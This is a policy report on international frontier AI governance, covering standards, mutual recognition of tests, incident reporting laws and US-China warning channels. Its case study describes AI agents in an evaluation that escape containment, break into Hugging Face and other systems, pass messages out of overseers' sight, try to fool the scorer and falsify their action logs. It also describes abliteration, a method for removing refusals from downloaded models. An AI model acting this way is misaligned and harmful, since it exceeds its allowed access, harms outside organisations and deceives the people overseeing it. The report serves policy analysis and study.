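The European work has more legal force, and has taken longer than planned. According to a timeline published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, wanted them by April 2025, and later moved the deadline to August 2026. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for developing them. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) describes an exceptional fast track that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote if a draft does well in consultation, and leave any comments for the next version.

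CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first result, a quality management standard for companies that provide high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this citation gives companies that follow a standard a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal duties the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published documents from the responsible European committee and 35 more in development.

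EN 18286 was not written for frontier models, and the Commission has held off on standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the existing code of practice first. Waiting is reasonable while the science is changing, because a bad standard is hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around it. But it leaves foreign regulators without an official European test method to compare with their own.

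In the United States, a standards committee called INCITS began work in 2026 on a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including cyber and biological threats. ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The federal testing institute, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to help industry develop voluntary standards, to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international ones, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The last two aims could conflict, since other governments are less likely to adopt an American standard if they see it as a way to weaken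 their own rules.

Britain's AI Security Institute also offers, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to develop voluntary practices with companies, and says these could later inform formal standards. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in September the three companies were considering a self-regulatory organisation. A few days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to make national and international frontier standards complementary. If these efforts produce four different frontier standards, they will add to the fragmentation that standards are supposed to reduce.

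### Does anyone accept another country's frontier tests?

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to oblige one jurisdiction to accept another's frontier model tests as its own. An unpublished agreement may exist, but it would be of little help to a developer that didn't know about it.

The existing agreements cover an earlier stage of cooperation. Britain and Australia agreed to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*. NAAIMES hopes its guidance will make evaluations more comparable. The signatories of the Paris declaration went somewhat further. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they promise a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with the non-sensitive findings in a standardised format. A regulator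 could still require its own test after reading those findings.

Even access to models has been uncertain between close partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph, says that the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, but had dropped the request by 11 October. A recognition agreement would need to survive that kind of reversal. Otherwise, a developer could plan a launch around a test that later stopped counting.

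### Twenty weeks or eight

Suppose five jurisdictions each require a four-week test before release, a plausible length given that the voluntary American scheme allows up to 30 days of access. In every jurisdiction, three weeks cover the same hazards, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the fourth covers local matters, such as how well the safeguards work in the national language.

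If the developer takes the tests one after another, testing lasts 5 × 4 = 20 weeks. If one jurisdiction tests the common part and the others accept its result, testing lasts 3 + (5 × 1) = 8 weeks. Recognition saves twelve weeks, which is a long time in a field where leading models may be overtaken within months.

Recognition shortens the delay this much only because the tests run in sequence. If all five jurisdictions started on the same day, the developer would wait four weeks with or without recognition. Recognition would still reduce the testing work from 20 weeks to 8, and the institutes could assign their scarce experts to other work. A government worried mainly about delay could therefore get much of the benefit from a shared testing calendar, without trusting anyone else's results. The developer would need enough staff and secure access to support five teams at once.

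Mutual recognition can reduce safety by replacing several tests with one. Suppose a test of the common hazards misses a particular danger 20% of the time. The chance that five independent tests would all miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. With a single recognised test, the chance is 20%, which is 625 times as high.

But real tests are not independent. Institutes read the same research, use some of the same benchmarks and test models that may detect all of their tests. Suppose that half of each test's 20% miss rate comes from a blind spot that every institute shares. In that 10% of cases, all the tests fail, however many there are. In the remaining 90%, each test independently misses the danger one time in nine, which keeps its overall miss rate at 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 20%. The probability that five tests all miss the danger is then 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵, or almost exactly 10%.

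| Who tests the common hazards | Weeks, in sequence | Danger missed if tests are independent | Danger missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five jurisdictions | 20 | 0.032% | 10.0% |
| Two, and the other three accept the results | 11 | 4% | 11.1% |
| One, and the other four accept the result | 8 | 20% | 20% |

If the tests share a blind spot, a second test lowers the miss rate from 20% to 11.1%, and the next three together lower it by only about one more percentage point. On these numbers, it makes sense for two institutes with deliberately different methods to test for the common hazards and for the rest to accept their findings. This takes three weeks longer than a single test. The case for more tests would be stronger if they were independent.

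All of this assumes that somebody acts when one test finds a danger. Five tests protect all five countries only if the institute that finds the danger tells the others, or the developer fixes it everywhere. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one of five independent tests will flag it about 23% of the time, and the developer may have to delay the release while it investigates.

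Aviation shows the risk of many regulators relying on one. European officials had largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, as aviation agreements encouraged them to do. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found serious gaps in the American regulator's oversight of the plane's flight-control software. The European regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft return to service. It continued to recognise American certification but looked much harder at the parts where a mistake could be fatal. AI regulators could do the same from the start by recognising each other's routine tests first and tests for catastrophic hazards last.

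### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Evidence on what frontier testing costs developers is poor. The figure in circulation is for a different group of products. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. That estimate is little help in working out what a frontier developer pays to have a model tested for loss of control or for its ability to help with weapons.

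It does illustrate why fixed costs matter to small firms. A bill of €40,400 is about 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, and 0.004% for one that earns €1 billion. In the five-country example, if each week of testing cost a developer €50,000 in staff time and computing, recognition would save it €600,000. That is less than 1% of the budget for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but 12% of the funding of a start-up that has raised €5 million.

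Few start-ups build frontier models, though, so most of the direct savings from recognising frontier tests would go to large companies. Smaller firms tend to build products on other companies' models. They gain if a regulator lets them rely on tests the developer has already passed, and if they can sell abroad without working out new rules for every market. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm funded, point to databases of more than 200 American state and federal laws and more than 1,400 international standards relating to AI. Firms often don't know which of these to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance, though a large company can employ people to find out.

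*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that cooperation between institutes is in the big developers' own interest, because they don't want to supply the same information repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. This seems right as a prediction, but there may be little duplication so far. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes separate partnerships with the American institute, focused on improving adversarial testing, and the British one, focused on high-risk capabilities and safeguards, which overlap only in part. Mutual recognition will save developers more if more governments make testing compulsory, as Microsoft now wants.

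Evidence on delayed releases is similarly indirect. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its American and British launch, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment when it withheld image-processing models from the EU. These cases show that companies hold products back from markets with different rules, but both disputes were largely about personal data, and neither company was waiting for a second safety test. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation when they are lobbying against it. Nobody seems to have measured how long repeated frontier testing has delayed releases.

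The EU's experience suggests that late standards can also burden companies. Companies were due to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026, before most of the standards explaining how to do so would be ready. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, a law that moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, cite delays in preparing the standards. According to a summary from the Austrian Parliament, the proposal also extended some relief for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones.

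The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU gained time without fixing excessive demands. Extra time helps a firm that was waiting for a standard, but it helps much less if the standard describes a quality management system that a twelve-person company cannot run.

Whether that happens depends partly on who writes the standards. Committee work takes years of unpaid expert time, which large companies can spare more easily. *Position* warns that standards may shut out newcomers or serve established firms unless the process includes balanced participation and help for those with few resources. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the EU's ombudsman that private bodies were writing far-reaching AI standards without enough transparency or inclusion. The ombudsman found no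 maladministration by the Commission but called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four while involving more small firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still very slow for frontier AI. But the most obvious way to go faster is to drop steps such as the formal vote, and small firms may be the ones that need those steps to be heard.

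Harmonisation also has a drawback for users, because a test shared by every country may not work especially well in languages other than English. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends balancing standard tests with ones adapted to local languages and norms. In the five-country example, the fourth week is for these adapted tests, and a government that skipped it to save time would be relying on safeguards that may be weaker in its own language.

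### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers are the hardest case for common rules. Users with modest skill can remove the safeguards from the copies they download. One method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing a request and edits the weights to suppress it. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add a filter or shut the model down. An open-weight developer can't do any of this for copies that others have downloaded.

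People who want tighter limits on open weights stress that nobody can recall a release, even if a tester discovers a week later that the model is good at designing pathogens. They also think an ordinary test is falsely reassuring, since it measures a version with safeguards that an attacker would remove. An institute may not get a chance to test a model before release. CAISSI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, but a report on a model that is already public can mainly help others prepare for it.

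Defenders of open weights reply that closed models concentrate power in a few companies, most of them American. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad. A university can study how the model works inside, and a country whose language has few speakers can adapt it without waiting for a company to do so. Open weights also help safety research. The joint tests of NAAIMES relied heavily on open-weight models because every institute could get them. Rules that require constant monitoring of users would effectively ban open release, even for models that pose little danger.

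The Paris declaration does not settle the dispute. Developers acknowledged both the risk of people removing safeguards, including by abliteration, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They committed to being able to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. Mistral and Hugging Face, which depend on open models, could sign this alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not sign.

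Much of the disagreement is about how much a model adds to what people can already get. If an equally capable model is freely available, blocking another one does little for safety and harms the small developer who made it. If the new model would give many people a dangerous ability for the first time, the benefits to research are a poor reason to release it immediately. Testers can examine this by removing the model's safeguards and comparing it with models already available. This takes more work than a normal test, and a small developer would probably need a government institute to do it. Delay can also be useful, and Microsoft urges governments to use the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target.

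Each government can decide whether a foreign test is good enough before it lets in a closed model, but it has much less choice when the weights are open. If one country allows a release, people in the other four can download the model the same day, whether or not their governments have agreed to recognise the test.

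## Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

Tests will miss some dangers, so countries also need to hear about problems discovered after testing. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, whether or not an incident has occurred. For example, a developer that discovers a new jailbreak may tell its competitors so that they can block it too. Incident reporting means telling a designated body that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

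*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title and treats the common habit of using them interchangeably as a practical mistake. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the paper's account, companies, researchers and governments all share information with one another, usually by agreement, and sharing stops working if participants fear that a regulator or a rival will use what they share against them. Incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law requires them. The law typically sets a deadline and keeps the report confidential. The affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff lead the incident response and call in outside specialists or government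 agencies as needed. OpenAI's outside experts in July 2026 worked for its lawyers, which can keep their findings out of court under American law.

Merging information sharing, incident reporting and incident response tends to make all three work worse. If a remark in a sharing forum could count as a formal report, companies would have lawyers clear it first, and would share fewer of the early, half-understood warnings that make sharing worthwhile. If the law made every near miss reportable, serious reports could get lost among trivial ones. A short deadline for fully explaining an incident's cause encourages guesswork and takes engineers away from containing the damage. An authority that collects reports may also have nobody who can act on them.

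The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows the risk of making them too narrow.

### What companies tell one another

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards, and not to build better products. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, though it gives no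 figures.

Sharing through the Forum is probably the quickest way to get a warning about a jailbreak to another big American developer, but the warning doesn't reach much further. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it could share with governments. None of the Chinese developers took part, nor did Mistral or Hugging Face.

### What the law requires

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has tried to give countries a common vocabulary for incidents. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects cases mainly from news reports, so it can't reveal what companies have kept quiet. Its common reporting framework lists the details that an incident report should contain, such as the system involved and the harm it did. The OECD also separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Companies don't have to report anything to the OECD, so the framework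 matters mainly if regulators copy it. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible".

The AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and requires reports to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for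 a death. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules or for supplying incomplete information.

In the United States, reporting duties come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in 2027. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

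Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November and that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports can be very short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists their contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the developer was using the model internally.

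The table compares the main schemes as of early December 2026.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (voluntary) | None needed; covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None | Other member companies | Recipients may use it only for listed safety purposes |
| OECD monitor and framework (voluntary) | Incidents and hazards, mostly from the news | None | The public | None |
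| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect it, but may share it with non-EU countries that sign confidentiality agreements |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt from public records law |
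| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's new digital office, DIGIT; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt from public records law; DIGIT may pass it to other government bodies |

Both state laws also require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* sets out the Californian version. This is one of the few rules that cover what happens inside a company before it releases a model, but the summaries include only what the developer has already assessed, so they would not reveal a danger it had overlooked.

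The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Developers could make such a report before any harm occurs, which most of the state categories do not provide for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents shared an internal service, made by JFrog, that supplied software packages. They used it to pass messages to one another and eventually to reach the internet.

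| Date (2026) | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes on the shared service, and some reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team sees an agent do both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an evaluation | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator-level control of the service, takes it offline and resumes cyber tests on 7 July | OpenAI tells JFrog about the flaw on 6 July |
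| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet and, from 11 July, compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI does not yet know of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | The public and law enforcement, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | New alerts lead OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July |
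| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 31 July | A Commission official confirms that OpenAI had informed it before going public | The European Commission already knew |
| 26 August | METR, the independent evaluator, publishes its investigation | The public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI had an alert, a team that investigated it and a way to tell a supplier about a flaw, but it restarted the tests anyway.

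Hugging Face found the breach itself and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement. According to SecurityBrief UK, it did not yet know which model had powered the attack, or whether the attackers had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the companies compared evidence and found that they had been examining some of the same stolen credentials. This ordinary incident response identified the source of the attack within hours, but only after both companies had noticed something wrong. A foreign government that had to react between 16 and 20 July could easily have blamed a criminal group or a rival state.

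OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, cut the agents' network access and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents using the board had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seemed to be studying the automated scorer in order to fool it, more than trying to steal an answer key.

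The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

This is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence about how the company did. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and excluded its own response and planned fixes from the scope. It could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but an investigator who depends on being invited back will always be under some pressure over what it writes. METR admits that it considered whether its report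 might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting, but it stands by its findings.

In September the UN's Scientific Panel on AI gave its own account of the breakout in a brief on AI agents. The Center on International Cooperation dates the brief to the opening of the General Assembly. The main events were already public, so the brief's contribution was to give every UN member an account from neither the company nor investigators it had invited. It came two months after the attack, too late to serve as a warning, though it could still inform policy.

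Until Australia disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its databases, other governments could treat the July attack as a matter between two US-based companies.

### Did any rule require notice to a foreign government?

In July 2026, no American law seems to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to anyone, and the European reporting duty probably did not cover the model mainly responsible.

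At a California state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Nobody was hurt, so the only category that might have applied was the one on deception. That category applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

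In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. A month later, METR's report showed that the agents had tried. The deception condition now looks fairly easy to meet, but the catastrophic risk condition is still debatable. California had good reason to reconsider its answer after 26 August. Arnold and Llerena also object more broadly that a law should not require proof of deception before anyone has to file a report, because reports are supposed to produce this kind of information.

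New York's law would not have changed much, since it uses the same definition and was not yet in force. It lets the state pass reports to "other governmental entities", but doesn't require this or specify whether foreign entities are included.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a cross-border duty, because it can make an American company report to a foreign authority. But as Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the duty applies to models on the EU market, and the Act exempts testing before a model reaches that market. OpenAI has described the main model in the incident as a research prototype it never intended to release. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe.

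The European Commission heard about the attack anyway. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed a breakout of its own, both informed the Commission "bilaterally" of their incidents before these became public. OpenAI had an incentive to do so because the Commission could fine it from 2 August. A government without a similar power, or without a large market, has less reason to expect companies to inform it.

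In a separate case that year, OpenAI did file an incident report with the European Commission. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board for two months, making about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web points out that the rules set no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm. The rules also depend on the developer noticing the behavior, and nobody responsible for monitoring these agents noticed it.

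Shorter reporting deadlines would help only if the clock started early enough. If all the rules had applied in July and the clock had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had administrator-level control of an internal service, reports would have been due by 8 July under New York's 72-hour rule, 10 July under the EU code's five-day rule, and 20 July under California's fifteen-day rule. The agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, so the New York and EU deadlines would have required a report before the attack. If the clock had instead started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, every deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July.

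An early report would not have prevented the attack by itself. The authority would also have needed someone able to ask why OpenAI was restarting the tests before its leaders understood the message board. None of the laws in the table gives a foreign institute the right to ask that question. A careful reviewer might also have thought to warn Hugging Face, because agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

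### Obstacles and possible answers

The dispute over what counts as an incident is the hardest to settle. Arnold and Llerena want broad triggers covering any information that would change people's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected ability in biology or a failure of containment. The Forum wants specific thresholds and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Its worry about noise is reasonable, and experience in cybersecurity shows the risk of vague terms. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022 but still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

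Reporting in stages would narrow the gap between the two positions. A law could require a brief notice at a low threshold and a full account later if the authority asks for it. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where preparing a detailed report would interfere with containing the damage. A few dozen short notices a year from the handful of frontier developers would not overwhelm a competent office. OpenAI could then have sent a paragraph in early July and left the analysis of causes until August.

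Countries could make such notices useful to one another without identical laws by agreeing on a few shared fields, drawn from the OECD framework, and accepting the same form. New York can already do something similar within the United States by designating a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own. A developer can then comply by following the federal rule and sending the state a copy. This kind of mutual recognition of reports requires much less trust than mutual recognition of tests.

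Legal liability gives companies a reason not to report incidents. After OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and a competitor may conclude that it is safer not to disclose. The Commission responds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this principle to European data-breach rules, under which notifying a regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty, but expresses doubt that the principle will hold in practice.

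Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, which pilots must report elsewhere. A similar channel for AI near misses could work if the body running it had no power to fine anyone. Reports would be much harder to keep anonymous, though, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Most people in the industry could guess which company had 1,200 agents running one cybersecurity test. Companies would therefore have to rely mainly on legal protection, which should not cover a company that hides a serious incident and reports a trivial one. Individual employees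 need protection as well, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies.

Aviation also has an international convention under which the country where a serious accident happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Those countries may take part in the investigation, which aims to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame. A comparable rule for AI would connect the developer's government with the governments of any countries whose systems an agent entered. It would also give investigators a legal right of access, so they would not depend on an invitation as METR did.

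Sharing incident information can put trade secrets at risk, but the risk is manageable. Investigators may need to see how a company trains and tests its models, while a foreign government usually needs to know only what happened, whether it is still happening and what to check. New York's law keeps incident reports out of public records and lets officials consider trade secrets before sharing any information. However, this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the system is working, and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2028. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the useful early analysis of the July attack came from outside experts discussing it in public.

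Competition law matters most for exchanges between companies. Rivals who meet to discuss dangerous capabilities could also learn about one another's products and coordinate their releases. The Forum's limits on what members may share, and how they may use it, reduce that risk. Regulators could reduce it further by publishing guidance on which exchanges they consider lawful. They should also check whether smaller developers can get the same warnings, because the largest companies could gain a competitive advantage by sharing safety knowledge only among themselves.

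Disclosure can also help attackers. The cybersecurity industry handles this through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix (often 90 days) and then publishes. OpenAI took the first step on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the flaw its agents had exploited. Two days later the agents were reaching the internet again, and the attack that followed relied on a different flaw. Coordinated disclosure worked for the original flaw, but it isn't designed to report the more important finding that a group of agents was discovering such flaws without instructions and sharing them. Some of that behaviour also has no quick fix to wait for before publishing. JFrog can patch its software, but a developer may need months to change how a model behaves, and other companies' models may behave the same way.

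A collection of incident reports would attract attackers, so governments need a secure way to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Arnold and Llerena single out Illinois as a state where some reports on companies' internal use of AI could be confined to one agency, so it may be unable to use such a channel fully.

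The most usable legal tool for sharing information across borders is Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU authorities under a confidentiality agreement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The planned American–Chinese channel and the alert system in the Paris declaration may eventually meet some of that need. In the meantime, a country such as Australia could seek an agreement with the Commission under Article 78(5). It would then depend on the Commission for information about an American company, and would learn only about incidents that the company had to report or chose to report.

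## Warning channels between rival governments: the United States and China

The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, have agreed to set up a warning channel, a standing line between governments for urgent notice of serious AI incidents. The two countries do not trust each other, so they chose a simpler arrangement than the confidentiality agreements and exchanges of incident reports that are possible between governments that broadly do.

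Most obviously, a warning channel lets a government that learns of a dangerous AI system loose in the other country's networks say so before the damage spreads. It can also help with attribution, or working out who or what caused an incident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese views. An early message gives the other side a reason to wait for evidence before retaliating, even though it can't prove that the incident was an accident.

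A warning channel leaves both governments free to build what they like and, unless they agree otherwise, to say nothing. It differs from an arms agreement, which limits what states may build or do, and from reporting duties, which fall on companies. Politicians tend to announce warning channels together with dialogues, which are scheduled meetings where officials discuss risks in general.

### From Geneva to Washington

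American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define "control" or provide any way to verify it.

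The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as criminal groups, and could begin within four to eight weeks.

The talks took about four months to begin. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed that their militaries should conclude a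 separate memorandum on crisis communication.

Holding the first session within the trade talks got officials to meet, but the AI dialogue may end if the trade talks collapse. ABC News reported that the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

### Two versions of one agreement

The United States and China each published their own account. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American wording alongside the Chinese text.

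| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

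"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The difference is probably harmless while everyone knows what Trump means. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and a later official who read the American text that way could decide that the agreement did not cover an ordinary AI agent attacking a hospital. A shared list of incidents would settle what the agreement covers, but neither text has one.

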